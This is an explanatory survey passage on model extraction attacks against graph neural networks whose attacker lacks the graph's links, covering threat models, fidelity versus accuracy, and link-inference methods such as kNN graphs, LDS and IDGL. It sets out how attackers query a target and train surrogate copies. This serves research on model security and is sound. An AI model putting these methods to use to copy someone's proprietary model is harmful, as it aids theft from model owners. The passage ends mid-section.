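# Model extraction attacks on graph neural networks when the attacker does not know the graph

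## What does copying a graph neural network involve, and why do missing links matter?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about items based on what each item is like and which other items it is linked to. GNNs are typically used to recommend products, detect fraud and predict molecular properties. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that cloud providers now sell access to trained GNNs, though its experiments, like most in this field, use public research datasets.

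A model extraction attack trains a copy of a graph neural network (GNN) from its answers to queries. The network under attack is called the target model, and the copy is called the surrogate model. An attacker copying an image classifier has the whole input, a picture, but one copying a GNN may have data about each node without the links between nodes. For example, someone who has scraped user profiles from a social network may not know who is friends with whom.

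### How a graph neural network makes a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. Every node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For a Cora paper, these numbers show whether the paper contains each word in a fixed vocabulary of 1,433 words. The task, called node classification, is to assign each paper to one of seven classes.

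The adjacency matrix is a table that stores the links. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 where they are not. Most entries are 0. Cora has 5,429 links among about 3.7 million possible pairs, so guessing pairs at random would find a link about once in 675 tries.

GNNs use the links through message passing. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes the general form. For every node, each layer aggregates the neighbours' current vectors (lists of numbers) into one, then combines the result with the node's own vector. A node's vector reflects its direct neighbours after one layer, and also their neighbours after two.

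The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the usual example and the target in many extraction experiments. With two layers, it computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â · X · W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

- X is the feature matrix, with one row per node.
- Â is the adjacency matrix A after two adjustments. First, every node gets a link to itself, so that its own features count. Then each entry is divided by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of links of the two nodes, self-links included.
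- W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. W⁽⁰⁾ turns features into a shorter list of hidden values, and W⁽¹⁾ turns hidden values into one score per class.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.
- Softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
- Z is the output, with one row of class probabilities per node.

Multiplying by Â is the message-passing step, which replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Xu and colleagues write this as a plain average, which is exact when a node and its neighbours all have the same number of links. Otherwise, neighbours with more links get less weight. For example, if a node's only neighbour has 99 links, the node's own features get a weight of 0.5 and the neighbour's get about 0.07.

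The network learns only its weights, and the adjacency matrix A is input data. With 16 hidden values, the default in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, a GCN for Cora has 23,040 weights. An attacker wants those weights, or others that give the same answers, but every answer depends on both the weights and Â, the matrix computed from A.

Other GNNs differ mainly in how they combine neighbours' vectors. GraphSAGE (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017, *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*) randomly samples a node's neighbours, summarises their vectors and attaches the summary to the node's own vector. The graph attention network, or GAT (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017, *Graph Attention Networks*), learns to give each neighbour its own weight, computed from the features of the two nodes. The graph isomorphism network, or GIN (Xu and colleagues), adds the neighbours' vectors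 instead of averaging them, so three identical neighbours count for more than one.

### The same features, different answers

Take a toy network in which every node has a single number as its feature. The network averages that number over the node and its neighbours, and the sign of the average is the predicted class. Consider a node with the value 1:

| Neighbour | Average | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
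| none | 1 | positive |
| one node of value −2 | (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5 | negative |
| one node of value 3 | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 | positive |

The node's own feature is the same in all three rows, and yet the class changes. (For two nodes with one link between them, the GCN's Â gives exactly this average.)

Suppose the toy network now multiplies the average by a weight w, which an attacker wants to find. The attacker queries the node of value 1 and gets the score −0.5. If the node has no neighbours, w must be −0.5. If it has one neighbour of value −2, w is 1, and if it has one neighbour of value 3, w is −0.25. All three weights fit the answer, but they give an isolated node of value 4 scores of −2, 4 and −1, so its predicted class depends on which links the attacker assumes. Pairs of features and answers therefore do not determine the model by themselves, and an attacker who assumes the wrong links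 can match every recorded answer and still get the wrong weights.

An attacker who ignores the links can still match many of the target's predictions, and how much the links would add depends on how informative the dataset's features are. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) includes a baseline attack that uses an ordinary neural network, which does not take an adjacency matrix as input. On Cora, this network labelled 58% of test papers correctly, against 82% for the target GCN. On Pubmed, a larger citation graph, the gap was much smaller, at 73% against 80%. The network's predictions matched the target's for 59% of the papers on Cora and 76% on Pubmed.

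Much of that variation comes from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class or have similar features. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. If the neighbour in the toy example had the value 1.4, the average would be 1.2, and leaving the link out would not change the class. Homophily therefore makes a missing link less harmful. It also helps attackers infer links from features, as several attacks do. But it can hinder the attacker too. DeFazio and Ramesh (2020), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a few planted nodes with unusual features may not shift the average of a uniform neighbourhood, in which case the target returns the same labels as before and the attacker learns nothing new.

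In heterophilic graphs, links often join unlike nodes. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on these graphs were systematically harder to steal, but only two of their ten datasets are heterophilic. Most published results come from citation, co-author and co-purchase graphs, whose strong homophily makes extraction easier for an attacker who doesn't have the links.

### Query, answer, train

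An extraction attack has three steps.

1. The attacker queries the target about a set of nodes. The nodes, their features and their links, real or guessed, make up the query graph.
2. The target returns an answer for each node.
3. The attacker runs a surrogate GNN over the query graph, compares its outputs with the target's answers and adjusts its weights to shrink the difference.

Some attacks go through these steps once, with a fixed set of nodes. Others repeat them, using the partly trained surrogate to choose the next queries.

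In some settings the attacker has to supply links along with the query. Step 3 needs links in any case, because the surrogate is itself a GNN and cannot pass messages without an adjacency matrix. This matrix need not be the true one, as long as it leads to good weights. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the task when it describes GNN extraction as reconstructing the graph's topology as well as the node labels.

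Even an attacker who knows the nearby links has trouble with the ones further out. DeFazio and Ramesh gave their attacker everything within two links of one node. They tested ten such nodes in Cora, chosen from those with medium-sized neighbourhoods, and the resulting patches contained between 11 and 141 papers. The attacker changed the features in a patch to resemble one class at a time, recorded the target's predictions and trained a surrogate model on the results. But papers at the edge of the patch also have neighbours outside it, which affected the predictions. To reduce that effect, DeFazio and Ramesh linked every paper in the patch to every other, which they admit would look highly suspicious to anyone watching the graph. With ten altered versions of the patch per class, the surrogates gave the same label as the target for 77% of Cora's papers on average.

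Targets also differ in how much information they return. A hard label is only the predicted class. A posterior lists the probability of every class, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so it also shows how likely the other classes were. Some services return an embedding, the network's internal vector for a node. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2021) tested embeddings of 64, 128 and 256 numbers. It also tested a fourth kind of answer, the t-SNE projection, which contains much less information because it reduces each embedding to two coordinates for plotting.

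A surrogate can copy its target better when it is trained on less detailed answers. In DeFazio and Ramesh's preliminary tests, the surrogate agreed with the target more often when they discarded the probabilities and trained it on the top class alone, which surprised them.

It also matters which nodes the attacker can query. A transductive model makes predictions only for nodes in the graph it was trained on. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN for Cora on the features and links of all 2,708 papers but the labels of only 140, then used it to predict the missing labels. An inductive model also accepts new nodes and whole new graphs. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for this, with a view to services that constantly gain new posts and users. The difference lies more in how people train and use a model than in its formula. The sizes of the GCN's weight matrices don't depend on the number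 of nodes, and Hamilton and colleagues derive an inductive version of the GCN with only small changes.

To attack a transductive model, an attacker must already have nodes in the owner's graph, and the missing links are particular facts about that graph. Shen and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic and instead attack inductive models, which an attacker can query with nodes the model has never processed. Their objection has some merit, but Wu and colleagues give a plausible example in which an attacker joins the graph of a financial credit network by opening a few accounts.

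### When is a copy a good copy?

An attacker cannot recover a network's exact weights from any number of queries, because different weights can produce identical outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that doubling all the weights that lead into a hidden value and halving all those that lead out of it leaves the outputs of a ReLU network unchanged. The same is true of the GCN formula. Researchers therefore judge a surrogate by its behaviour, using two measures.

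Accuracy is the share of test nodes that the surrogate labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of test nodes on which surrogate and target give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose that a target labels nodes 1 to 8 correctly and nodes 9 and 10 incorrectly, and that there are only two classes. Three surrogates might then compare as follows:

| Surrogate | Wrong on nodes | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
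| A | 9, 10 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 1, 2 | 80% | 60% |
| C | none | 100% | 80% |

A and B are equally accurate, but only A is a faithful copy. C is more accurate than the target, so its predictions must sometimes differ from the target's.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the attacker's motive. Shen and colleagues, following Jagielski and colleagues, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without the cost of building one, so accuracy matters and surrogate C would serve well. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a surrogate for preparing a further attack, for example by searching for inputs that the target will misclassify, without sending the target a stream of suspicious queries. This surrogate needs fidelity, because a weakness in it is useful only if the target shares it.

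On real data, a more accurate surrogate can have lower fidelity. In one of Wu and colleagues' attacks on Pubmed, the attacker knew the links around the queried nodes and trained a surrogate on the target's answers. It reached 74% accuracy and 89% fidelity. In another, the attacker never queried the target and trained a surrogate on a separate graph from the same field. It reached 80% accuracy but only 82% fidelity. The second attack was better for stealing an accurate model, while the first was better for reconnaissance because its surrogate matched the target more closely.

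Shen and colleagues nevertheless found that accuracy and fidelity rise and fall almost together, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 when the attacker knew the links. They suggest that an attacker doing reconnaissance, who cannot check fidelity without spending more queries, may just aim for accuracy. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because if target and surrogate are each right on 95% of nodes, both must be right on at least 90%, so fidelity cannot fall below 90%. Most of the targets in that study were more than 90% accurate. High accuracy is a reasonable stand-in for fidelity only when the target makes few mistakes. Wu and colleagues' GCN for Citeseer, another citation graph, was right on 71% of test nodes, and a surrogate of the same accuracy could in principle agree with it on as few as 43%.

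DeFazio and Ramesh posed the problem of extracting a graph neural network in a December 2019 preprint, with an attacker who knew all the nearby links. In October 2020, Wu and colleagues released the first version of their paper, which included attackers who had the features but no links; the conference version appeared in 2022. Shen and colleagues extended extraction to inductive networks in December 2021, both with and without the links.

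## What is the attacker assumed to know?

A threat model lists what an attacker knows and can do. In research on GNN extraction, some attackers start with part of the target's own graph, while others have no real data. The phrase "missing graph structure" can mean either that the service uses true links the attacker can't see or that it uses whatever links the attacker sends.

### From part of the graph to no data at all

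The attacker in DeFazio and Ramesh's experiments holds a patch of the graph around one central node and knows how common each feature is in each class. On Cora, this means knowing how often papers on each subject use each word in the vocabulary. DeFazio and Ramesh admit that such knowledge might be unrealistic or too expensive to obtain for a citation network with 1,000 classes.

The central node's answer depends only on the patch, but answers for the other nodes can also depend on papers outside it. The attacker invents neighbours to stand in for those papers:

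1. It compares the target's class probabilities for each node in the patch with those for the central node.
2. If a node has a higher probability for some class, the attacker gives it extra neighbours to account for the difference.
3. The number of extra neighbours is twice the difference in probability, multiplied by the node's number of links. For example, a node with 10 links and a probability 0.2 higher than the centre's gets 4.

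The invented neighbours exist only in the attacker's training data, so they need no extra queries and nobody watching the real graph can notice them. DeFazio and Ramesh don't compare results with and without them, so it is unclear how much the invented neighbours help.

Fidelity levelled off at a little over 80%. For a patch of 48 Cora papers, it was 67% when the attacker queried one altered version of the patch per class, 82% with five versions and 83% with 100. For a patch of 13 papers, it started at 36% but also reached 82%. On Pubmed, it reached 82% and 83% for the two patches tested. However, Cora has seven classes, so using 100 versions per class means altering the patch 700 times. DeFazio and Ramesh estimate that an attacker on a social network, where people often have hundreds of friends, would need about 10,000 cooperating users to control one patch.

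Wu and colleagues classify attackers by three kinds of knowledge: the features of some nodes in the target's graph, the links in that graph, and a shadow graph. A shadow graph is another real graph from the same domain, such as a different community in the same social network. Wu and colleagues built attacks for seven of the eight possible combinations of this knowledge, numbered 0 to 6.

Three of the seven attackers lack the target's links. In Attack-1, the attacker has only node features and infers links from them. In Attack-3, it has only a shadow graph, with class labels for some of its nodes, and never queries the target. In Attack-5, it has both node features and a shadow graph. Wu and colleagues left the eighth combination, in which the attacker has no node features, links or shadow graph, as an open problem. Such an attacker would see labels for nodes it knew nothing about, and would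 struggle to relate the target's outputs to its inputs.

Shen and colleagues use two types of attack. In Type I, the attacker knows the links between its query nodes, and in Type II it doesn't. Each type has three versions, depending on whether the target model returns posteriors, embeddings or t-SNE projections. The query nodes must resemble those in the target's training graph but don't have to come from it.

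*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents StealGNN, an attack that needs no real data. The attacker generates both features and links, sends them to the target and receives hard labels. It must know how many features per node the target takes as input, which Zhuang and colleagues assume it can find in the model's specifications. The attacker knows the inputs because it generates them, so StealGNN avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues left open, but it works only if the service accepts invented graphs.

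The table compares the threat models. "Some nodes" means the nodes that the attacker holds.

| Attack | Real features | Real links | Shadow graph | Target's answers | Who supplies the links for a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFazio and Ramesh | one patch, plus class frequencies | one patch | no | posteriors | attacker inside the patch, service outside it |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-0 | some nodes | around those nodes | no | hard labels | service |
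| Wu and colleagues, Attack-1 | some nodes | none | no | hard labels | service |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-2 | none | whole graph | no | hard labels | service |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-3 | none | none | yes | none | no queries |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-4 | some nodes | around those nodes | yes | hard labels | service |
| Wu and colleagues, Attack-5 | some nodes | none | yes | hard labels | service |
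| Wu and colleagues, Attack-6 | none | whole graph | yes | hard labels | service |
| Shen and colleagues, Type I | query nodes | between query nodes | no | posteriors, embeddings or t-SNE | attacker |
| Shen and colleagues, Type II | query nodes | none | no | posteriors, embeddings or t-SNE | attacker |
| Zhuang and colleagues, StealGNN | none | none | no | hard labels | attacker |

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* uses a simpler division into data-based extraction, where the attacker has data similar to the target's training data, and data-free extraction, where the attacker has no real data. This puts Attack-1 and Type II in the same category, even though the target computes its answers from the service's links in Attack-1 and from links the attacker supplies in Type II.

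### Who supplies the links?

When the server holds the graph, the attacker asks about a node and the service looks up that node's true links. Attack-1 works this way because its query nodes belong to the target's own graph. The target's answers reflect links that the attacker never sees and has to guess when training the surrogate.

When the client supplies the graph, the attacker sends the links along with the nodes and their features. A Type II attacker first infers the links without contacting the target, then submits the graph. The target uses only the neighbours in that graph, so the attacker knows which links produced each answer, even if every inferred link is wrong.

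A made-up example, which doesn't come from any of these papers, shows why this matters. Suppose the target computes a node's score as

y = w₁·x + w₂·m

where x is the node's own feature and m is the average of its neighbours' features. The true weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the attacker tries to find them by linear regression on a large number of answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, x and m are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

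If the graph is server-held, the attacker knows x and y but not m. It guesses the links and computes a guessed average, g. Suppose that g also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, is independent of x and has a correlation of 0.5 with m. The regression then gives

fitted w₂ = cov(y, g) / var(g) = w₂ · cov(m, g) / var(g) = 2 × 0.5 = 1

The attacker gets w₁ right, but its estimate of w₂ is half the true value. More queries of the same kind won't fix this, because they only bring the estimate closer to 1.

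The error can change predictions. For a node with x = −1.5 and m = 1, the target's score is positive (−1.5 + 2 = 0.5), but the surrogate's is negative (−1.5 + 1 = −0.5), even if the surrogate uses the node's true links. If the guesses were better, with a correlation of 0.9 with the true averages, the fitted w₂ would be 1.8 and the surrogate would get this node right.

If the client supplies the graph, the attacker sends the links that determine g, and the target returns y = x + 2g. The regression now recovers both weights, even if g does not resemble the node's real neighbourhood.

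Real attacks are more complicated because GNNs aren't linear and, when an attacker infers links from features, the guessed average depends on the node's own feature. Homophily also makes x and m similar, so the surrogate may attribute some of the neighbours' influence to the node itself. If the attacker will only use the surrogate with guessed links, halving w₂ is the best it can do, because unreliable information about neighbours should count for less. An attack's measured fidelity can therefore depend on which links researchers give the surrogate when they test it.

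Bad guesses can also hurt an attacker who supplies the links. In one comparison, Shen and colleagues gave nodes an average of 24 random links, and the surrogate was much less accurate than with inferred links. One possible reason is that random neighbourhoods have similar average features. If features are independent across nodes, the average of a feature over 24 random nodes has only 1/24 of the variance of that feature in a single node. The target's answers would then reveal little about how it handles the more distinctive neighbourhoods in real graphs.

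DeFazio and Ramesh's attacker deals with both situations at once, because it chooses the links inside its patch and the service adds the real links outside it.

A server-held graph does help the attacker in one way, because queries about existing nodes look normal. Wu and colleagues describe their queries as "legitimate-looking". A service that receives whole graphs from clients has more to inspect, and invented graphs might stand out.

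### Do the scenarios fit the attacks?

For Attack-1, Wu and colleagues imagine an attacker who exploits a weakness in a financial credit system and obtains customers' profiles but not their transactions. This fits a setting where the server holds the graph, since the credit system has the transactions. But the attacker also needs the model's prediction for every stolen profile, so the service would have to accept queries about other people's accounts. In the main experiments, the attacker had the features and predicted labels of about 25% of the nodes in the target's graph, or roughly 680 papers on Cora and 4,900 on Pubmed.

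An Attack-0 attacker with its own accounts could more plausibly ask for predictions about them. But if the model is transductive, the accounts would have to exist before the owner trained it, or the attacker would have to wait for the owner to retrain it.

Shen and colleagues offer two scenarios for Type II. In the first, the attacker collects user profiles from a social network such as Instagram or Tinder, which hides the connections of private accounts, and then steals a model the company offers. But the company already has the real connections and would presumably use them instead of links sent by a stranger. The server would then hold the graph, whereas Shen and colleagues tested Type II with a graph supplied by the client. The attack might do worse in this scenario than in the experiments, for the reason the regression example illustrates.

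In the second scenario, one department of a company has information about users and another has the graph of their relationships. The departments train a joint model without pooling their data, a method called vertical federated learning. An insider who can see only the user information then tries to copy the model. Here too, the department with the graph would probably supply the true links whenever the model makes a prediction. Neither scenario closely matches the attack that Shen and colleagues tested.

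Two papers use fraud detection to support opposite assumptions. Shen and colleagues list it as an application of Type I, on the grounds that transaction graphs are widely available. Zhuang and colleagues argue that attackers won't have the data, because a bank's transaction histories and user profiles are confidential. The second view seems more plausible for a bank's own records. But Zhuang and colleagues overstate what the earlier attacks require when they write that these assume access to the target's original training data, since Shen and colleagues require only similar data. A bank that guards its data so closely also seems unlikely to let outsiders submit invented transaction networks to its fraud detector.

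Zhuang and colleagues add three hypothetical cases in which competitors copy a company's recommendation system, a pharmaceutical company's model of drug effectiveness, and a financial institution's credit-risk model. The drug example doesn't fit their experiments well, because such a model would often make one prediction for a whole molecule, while they tested StealGNN on predictions about single nodes and links.

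The papers don't agree on which data are public either. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, friendships are public and interests are private. Shen and colleagues assume that profiles are public and friendships are private, and Zhuang and colleagues assume that both are private. Each assumption could hold on some platform, so it makes little sense to call any of them realistic in general.

A client-supplied graph would make more sense for a company that sells predictions to customers who have their own graphs. For example, a software firm might train a fraud detector and let small banks submit their transactions to it. Honest customers would know the links in their own graphs, but an attacker with a customer account and no transactions could invent transactions. This example is also hypothetical, but it fits Type II and StealGNN better than a social network or a single bank does.

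### Features, labels and model design

Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker's features come from the same distribution as the target's training data. They split each dataset at random, using 20% of the nodes to train the target, 30% for the attacker's queries and 50% for testing, so both sides use the same features, in the same order and with the same meanings. Someone who collects profiles from a website would have to convert the text and pictures into numbers in the same way as the model's owner, and might not know how.

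StealGNN requires the attacker to know only the number of features, but the feature values it generates can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the Cora dataset, each feature records whether a paper contains a particular word, so a value such as −0.3 has no obvious meaning. A service that checked its inputs could reject such a query.

More recent research relaxes the assumption about similar data. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) examines attacks on models that learn from many different graphs and return embeddings. One attacker knows the features of only a few nodes and their local neighbourhoods, and has to make up the missing features before querying the model. Another doesn't know which datasets the owner used for training, so it queries the model with other public graphs.

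Type II also assumes, less obviously, that the attacker has the class labels of its query nodes. Shen and colleagues use these labels to learn the links and again to train the surrogate's final classifier. The labels can't come from the target's responses, because the attacker learns the links before it sends any queries, and in some versions of the attack the target returns only embeddings or t-SNE coordinates.

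This is a strong assumption, because the query graph in the main experiments contained 30% of each dataset. The attacker would have had more labelled nodes than the owner used to train the target, and could train a useful GNN without querying the target, much as in Attack-3. To find out what the target's answers add, researchers would have to compare the surrogate with a model trained only on the same labels and inferred links. Attack-1 assumes less in this respect, because it uses the target's answers as labels.

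Knowing the target's architecture seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues gave their surrogates the same two-layer GCN design as their targets. DeFazio and Ramesh also assumed a two-layer GCN, but call this assumption "overly simplifying". Shen and colleagues tested every pairing of GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN as target and surrogate, and concluded that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. Zhuang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

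### What do real services accept and return?

The evidence about commercial services is thin. *CEGA* (2025), a paper on choosing queries for extraction, describes cloud services that let customers use pretrained GNNs, but it cites other research papers as support. *CITED* (2026), which proposes a way for owners to recognise stolen copies, says that services may return either labels or embeddings, depending on their interface. These researchers' accounts are weaker evidence than a provider's own documentation, which would show exactly what a client can send and what the service returns.

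The examples in earlier papers show that people build and distribute GNNs, but not that a commercial service would accept an arbitrary graph from a stranger or return t-SNE coordinates. Wu and colleagues name Amazon SageMaker and Google Cloud AutoML as places where owners can sell their models, but these are general machine-learning platforms. Shen and colleagues mention GROVER and DGL when they discuss GNNs that customers can query remotely, but GROVER is a pretrained model for molecules and DGL is a software library for building GNNs. Whether Type II or StealGNN would work against a deployed service is still an open question.

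Papers from 2025 and 2026 make some assumptions stricter, especially those about queries. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) object in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* that existing methods assume no hard limit on queries, although real limits can be severe. Their attacker builds the main part of the surrogate before querying the target. Zhuang and colleagues also list StealGNN's dependence on query access as a limitation.

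*Dagger* (2026) criticises earlier work for letting attackers obtain complete neighbourhoods, several links deep, from the target's training graph. Its own attacker can build queries only from the nodes it holds and the links between them, receives hard labels, and has a budget of 5% of the training graph. In *ATOM* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting extraction, the attacker knows part of the graph, perhaps from public profiles, and each query contains a node's direct neighbourhood and the features. Both attackers know real links, so these stricter settings are still easier for the attacker in one respect than Attack-1 or Type II.

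## How can links be inferred from node features?

An attacker who has node features but no links can guess that similar nodes are linked. The simplest methods measure how similar two nodes are and link the closest pairs. Graph structure learning also adjusts the links while training a GNN. Wu and colleagues' Attack-1 uses a structure-learning method called LDS, and Shen and colleagues' Type II attacks use one called IDGL. Other researchers designed both methods to improve classification when a graph is noisy or missing, and both need class labels as well as features.

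### Nearest neighbours and similarity thresholds

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. For two feature vectors xᵢ and xⱼ, it is

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

If the features record which words a document contains, the numerator is the number of distinct words the two documents share. Each length in the denominator is the square root of the number of distinct words in that document. The cosine ranges from 0, for documents with no words in common, to 1, for documents with the same words.

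For example, four documents might have the word sets {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {c,e,f} and {e,f,g}. Each has three words, so the cosine similarity of two documents is the number of words they share divided by 3.

| Documents | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a, b | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | c | 0.33 |
| 1 and 4 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | none | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | none | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | e, f | 0.67 |

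Suppose the real graph has citations between documents 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 3 and 4. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) graph links every node to the k nodes most similar to it. A threshold graph links every pair of nodes whose cosine similarity reaches a chosen value.

| Rule | Graph | Citation between 1 and 3 | Spurious links |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 2–1 and 3–4 | missed | none |
| k = 2 | 2–1–3–4, plus 2–3 and 1–4 | found | 2–3 and 1–4 |
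| threshold of 0.3 | 2–1–3–4 | found | none |

With k = 1, documents 1 and 3 each have a closer neighbour, so the citation between them is missing. With k = 2, document 2 must be assigned a second neighbour even though it shares no words with document 3 or 4. Breaking ties in favour of the lower number creates two spurious links, from document 2 to document 3 and from document 4 to document 1.

The threshold of 0.3 recovers the real graph only because it is just below 0.33, the cosine of documents 1 and 3. A threshold of 0.4 would miss the citation between them. If document 2 also cited document 4, no threshold could find that citation without linking every pair, because the cosine of those two documents is 0.

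The best k varies by dataset. Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks*, tried values from 2 to 20 for their kNN baselines and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on a set of labelled nodes. Chen, Wu and Zaki (2020), in *Iterative Deep Graph Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, chose 20, 24 and 40 for three small datasets. An attacker with no labels can build a kNN graph but has to guess k.

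A kNN graph can also have an unrealistic shape. Each node links to only k neighbours, but any number of other nodes can link to it, and Shen and colleagues note that some nodes often end up with extremely many links. *Informative Graph Structure Learning* (2026) points out that a node's most similar neighbours also tend to resemble each other, so each extra neighbour adds little information. Its proposed method selects neighbours that resemble the node but differ from each other.

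These graphs take little computation to build. Finding the neighbours means comparing every pair of nodes, about 3.7 million comparisons for Cora and 194 million for Pubmed, so the time grows with the square of the number of nodes. Memory use is much lower than the number of comparisons suggests, because a program can process one node at a time and store only its k links.

### LDS: a probability for every possible link

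LDS, short for Learning Discrete Structures, is the method that Franceschi and colleagues propose. It gives every possible link a probability, θᵢⱼ, and draws a random graph by including each link with that probability. The aim is to

choose θ to minimise E[F(w(θ), A)], where w(θ) minimises E[L(w, A)]

- A is an adjacency matrix drawn at random using the probabilities θ.
- w is the set of GNN weights.
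- L is the training loss, the network's error on one set of labelled nodes.
- F is the validation loss, its error on a separate set of labelled nodes.
- E is the average over all the graphs that θ could produce.

The weights therefore fit the training nodes, while the links have to help with nodes that the weights were not fitted to. Computing the averages exactly is impossible for any realistic graph. Four documents have six possible links and so 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs, but Cora has 3.7 million possible links. LDS works with samples instead:

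1. Build a kNN graph, with k set to 10 or 20. Give its links a probability of 1 and all other pairs a probability of 0.
2. In the inner loop, draw a graph and adjust the GNN's weights slightly to reduce the training loss. Repeat with a new graph each time.
3. In the outer loop, after every few inner steps, estimate how the validation loss would change if each probability rose slightly. Move each probability in the direction that reduces the loss, keeping it between 0 and 1.
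4. Stop when accuracy on a further group of labelled nodes no longer improves.
5. To make predictions, draw 16 graphs and average the network's outputs.

In the four-document example, LDS could start from the k = 1 graph, where the link between documents 1 and 3 has a probability of 0. Suppose step 3 estimates a slope of −2 for this link, meaning that raising the probability would lower the validation loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new probability is 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2, so the missing citation appears in about one in five sampled graphs. With the same step size, a link that starts with a probability of 1 and has a slope of 3 falls to 0.7.

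A sampled link is either present or absent, so LDS estimates the slopes by treating the 0 or 1 as an ordinary number that could rise slightly. This biases the estimate, but Franceschi and colleagues found that it still led to better graphs. The estimate must also include the link's effect on the weights, which LDS traces back through the most recent inner steps. Leaving out this effect made the results much worse, but tracing it back through 20 steps brought no significant gain over fewer.

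The table of probabilities limits how large the graph can be. For all of Pubmed, the matrix has 389 million entries and takes about 1.6 GB at four bytes each, and training needs more matrices of the same size for the gradients. *GSLB* (2023), a benchmark of structure-learning methods, reports that LDS ran out of memory on this dataset. Wu and colleagues could use LDS in their Pubmed attack, probably because they generated links only among the attacker's own nodes, which were a quarter of the total and so had about a sixteenth of the pairs.

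LDS is also slow to train. Chen and colleagues measured 390 seconds on Cora, against 3 seconds for a GCN that already had the links. LDS must be retrained to handle new nodes, because its table of link probabilities has no entries for them.

Franceschi and colleagues tested LDS on Cora and Citeseer after removing every link:

| Method | Accuracy on Cora | Accuracy on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, no links | 56.1% | 56.7% |
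| GCN on a kNN graph | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| LDS, starting from a kNN graph | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| GCN with all the real links | 79.8% | 70.7% |

On Cora, LDS closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between having no links and having the real ones. On Citeseer, it did slightly better than a GCN with the real links. But the comparison favours LDS, which used the labels of 250 validation nodes to adjust its links. The GCN learned its weights from 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 120 on Citeseer, and used the validation labels only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels.

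### IDGL: learning what counts as similar

IDGL, short for Iterative Deep Graph Learning, learns a measure of similarity that applies to every pair of nodes. Chen and colleagues define it as

sᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σₚ cos(wₚ ⊙ vᵢ, wₚ ⊙ vⱼ)

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors of the two nodes, wₚ is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each list of weights is called a "head", and the final similarity is the average over m heads.

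In the four-document example, suppose documents 1 and 3 are on the same subject and training doubles the weight of the word c. With one head, the cosine between documents 1 and 3 rises from 0.33 to 4/6 = 0.67. The cosines between documents 1 and 2 and between documents 3 and 4 both fall from 0.67 to 2/(√6 × √3) = 0.47. Documents 1 and 3 are now each other's nearest neighbours, and a k = 1 graph contains exactly the three real citations.

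IDGL alternates between improving the links and improving the nodes' embeddings:

1. Build a kNN graph from the raw features. Call its adjacency matrix A₀.
2. Compute the weighted similarities from the raw features and set those below a cutoff ε to zero. The result is A₁.
3. Run the GNN's first layer on a mixture of A₀ and A₁ to get an embedding for each node.
4. Compute the similarities again from the embeddings to get a new matrix, Aₜ, and mix the three graphs.
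5. Run the first layer on the mixture to get better embeddings, and return to step 4. Stop when the links barely change, or after 10 rounds.
6. Adjust the GNN's weights and the similarity weights together to reduce the classification error and a penalty on the graph. Then start again from step 2.

The mixture in step 4, after rescaling each matrix so that nodes with many links don't dominate, is

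Ã = λA₀ + (1 − λ)[ηAₜ + (1 − η)A₁]

The settings λ and η control the weight of each graph in the mixture. On Wine, a dataset of 178 wines with no graph, Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.8 and η = 0.7, so the kNN graph made up 80% of the mixture and the graph from the latest embeddings made up 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. On Cancer and Digits, two other datasets without graphs, the latest graph made up 7.5% and 6%.

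The penalty has three parts:

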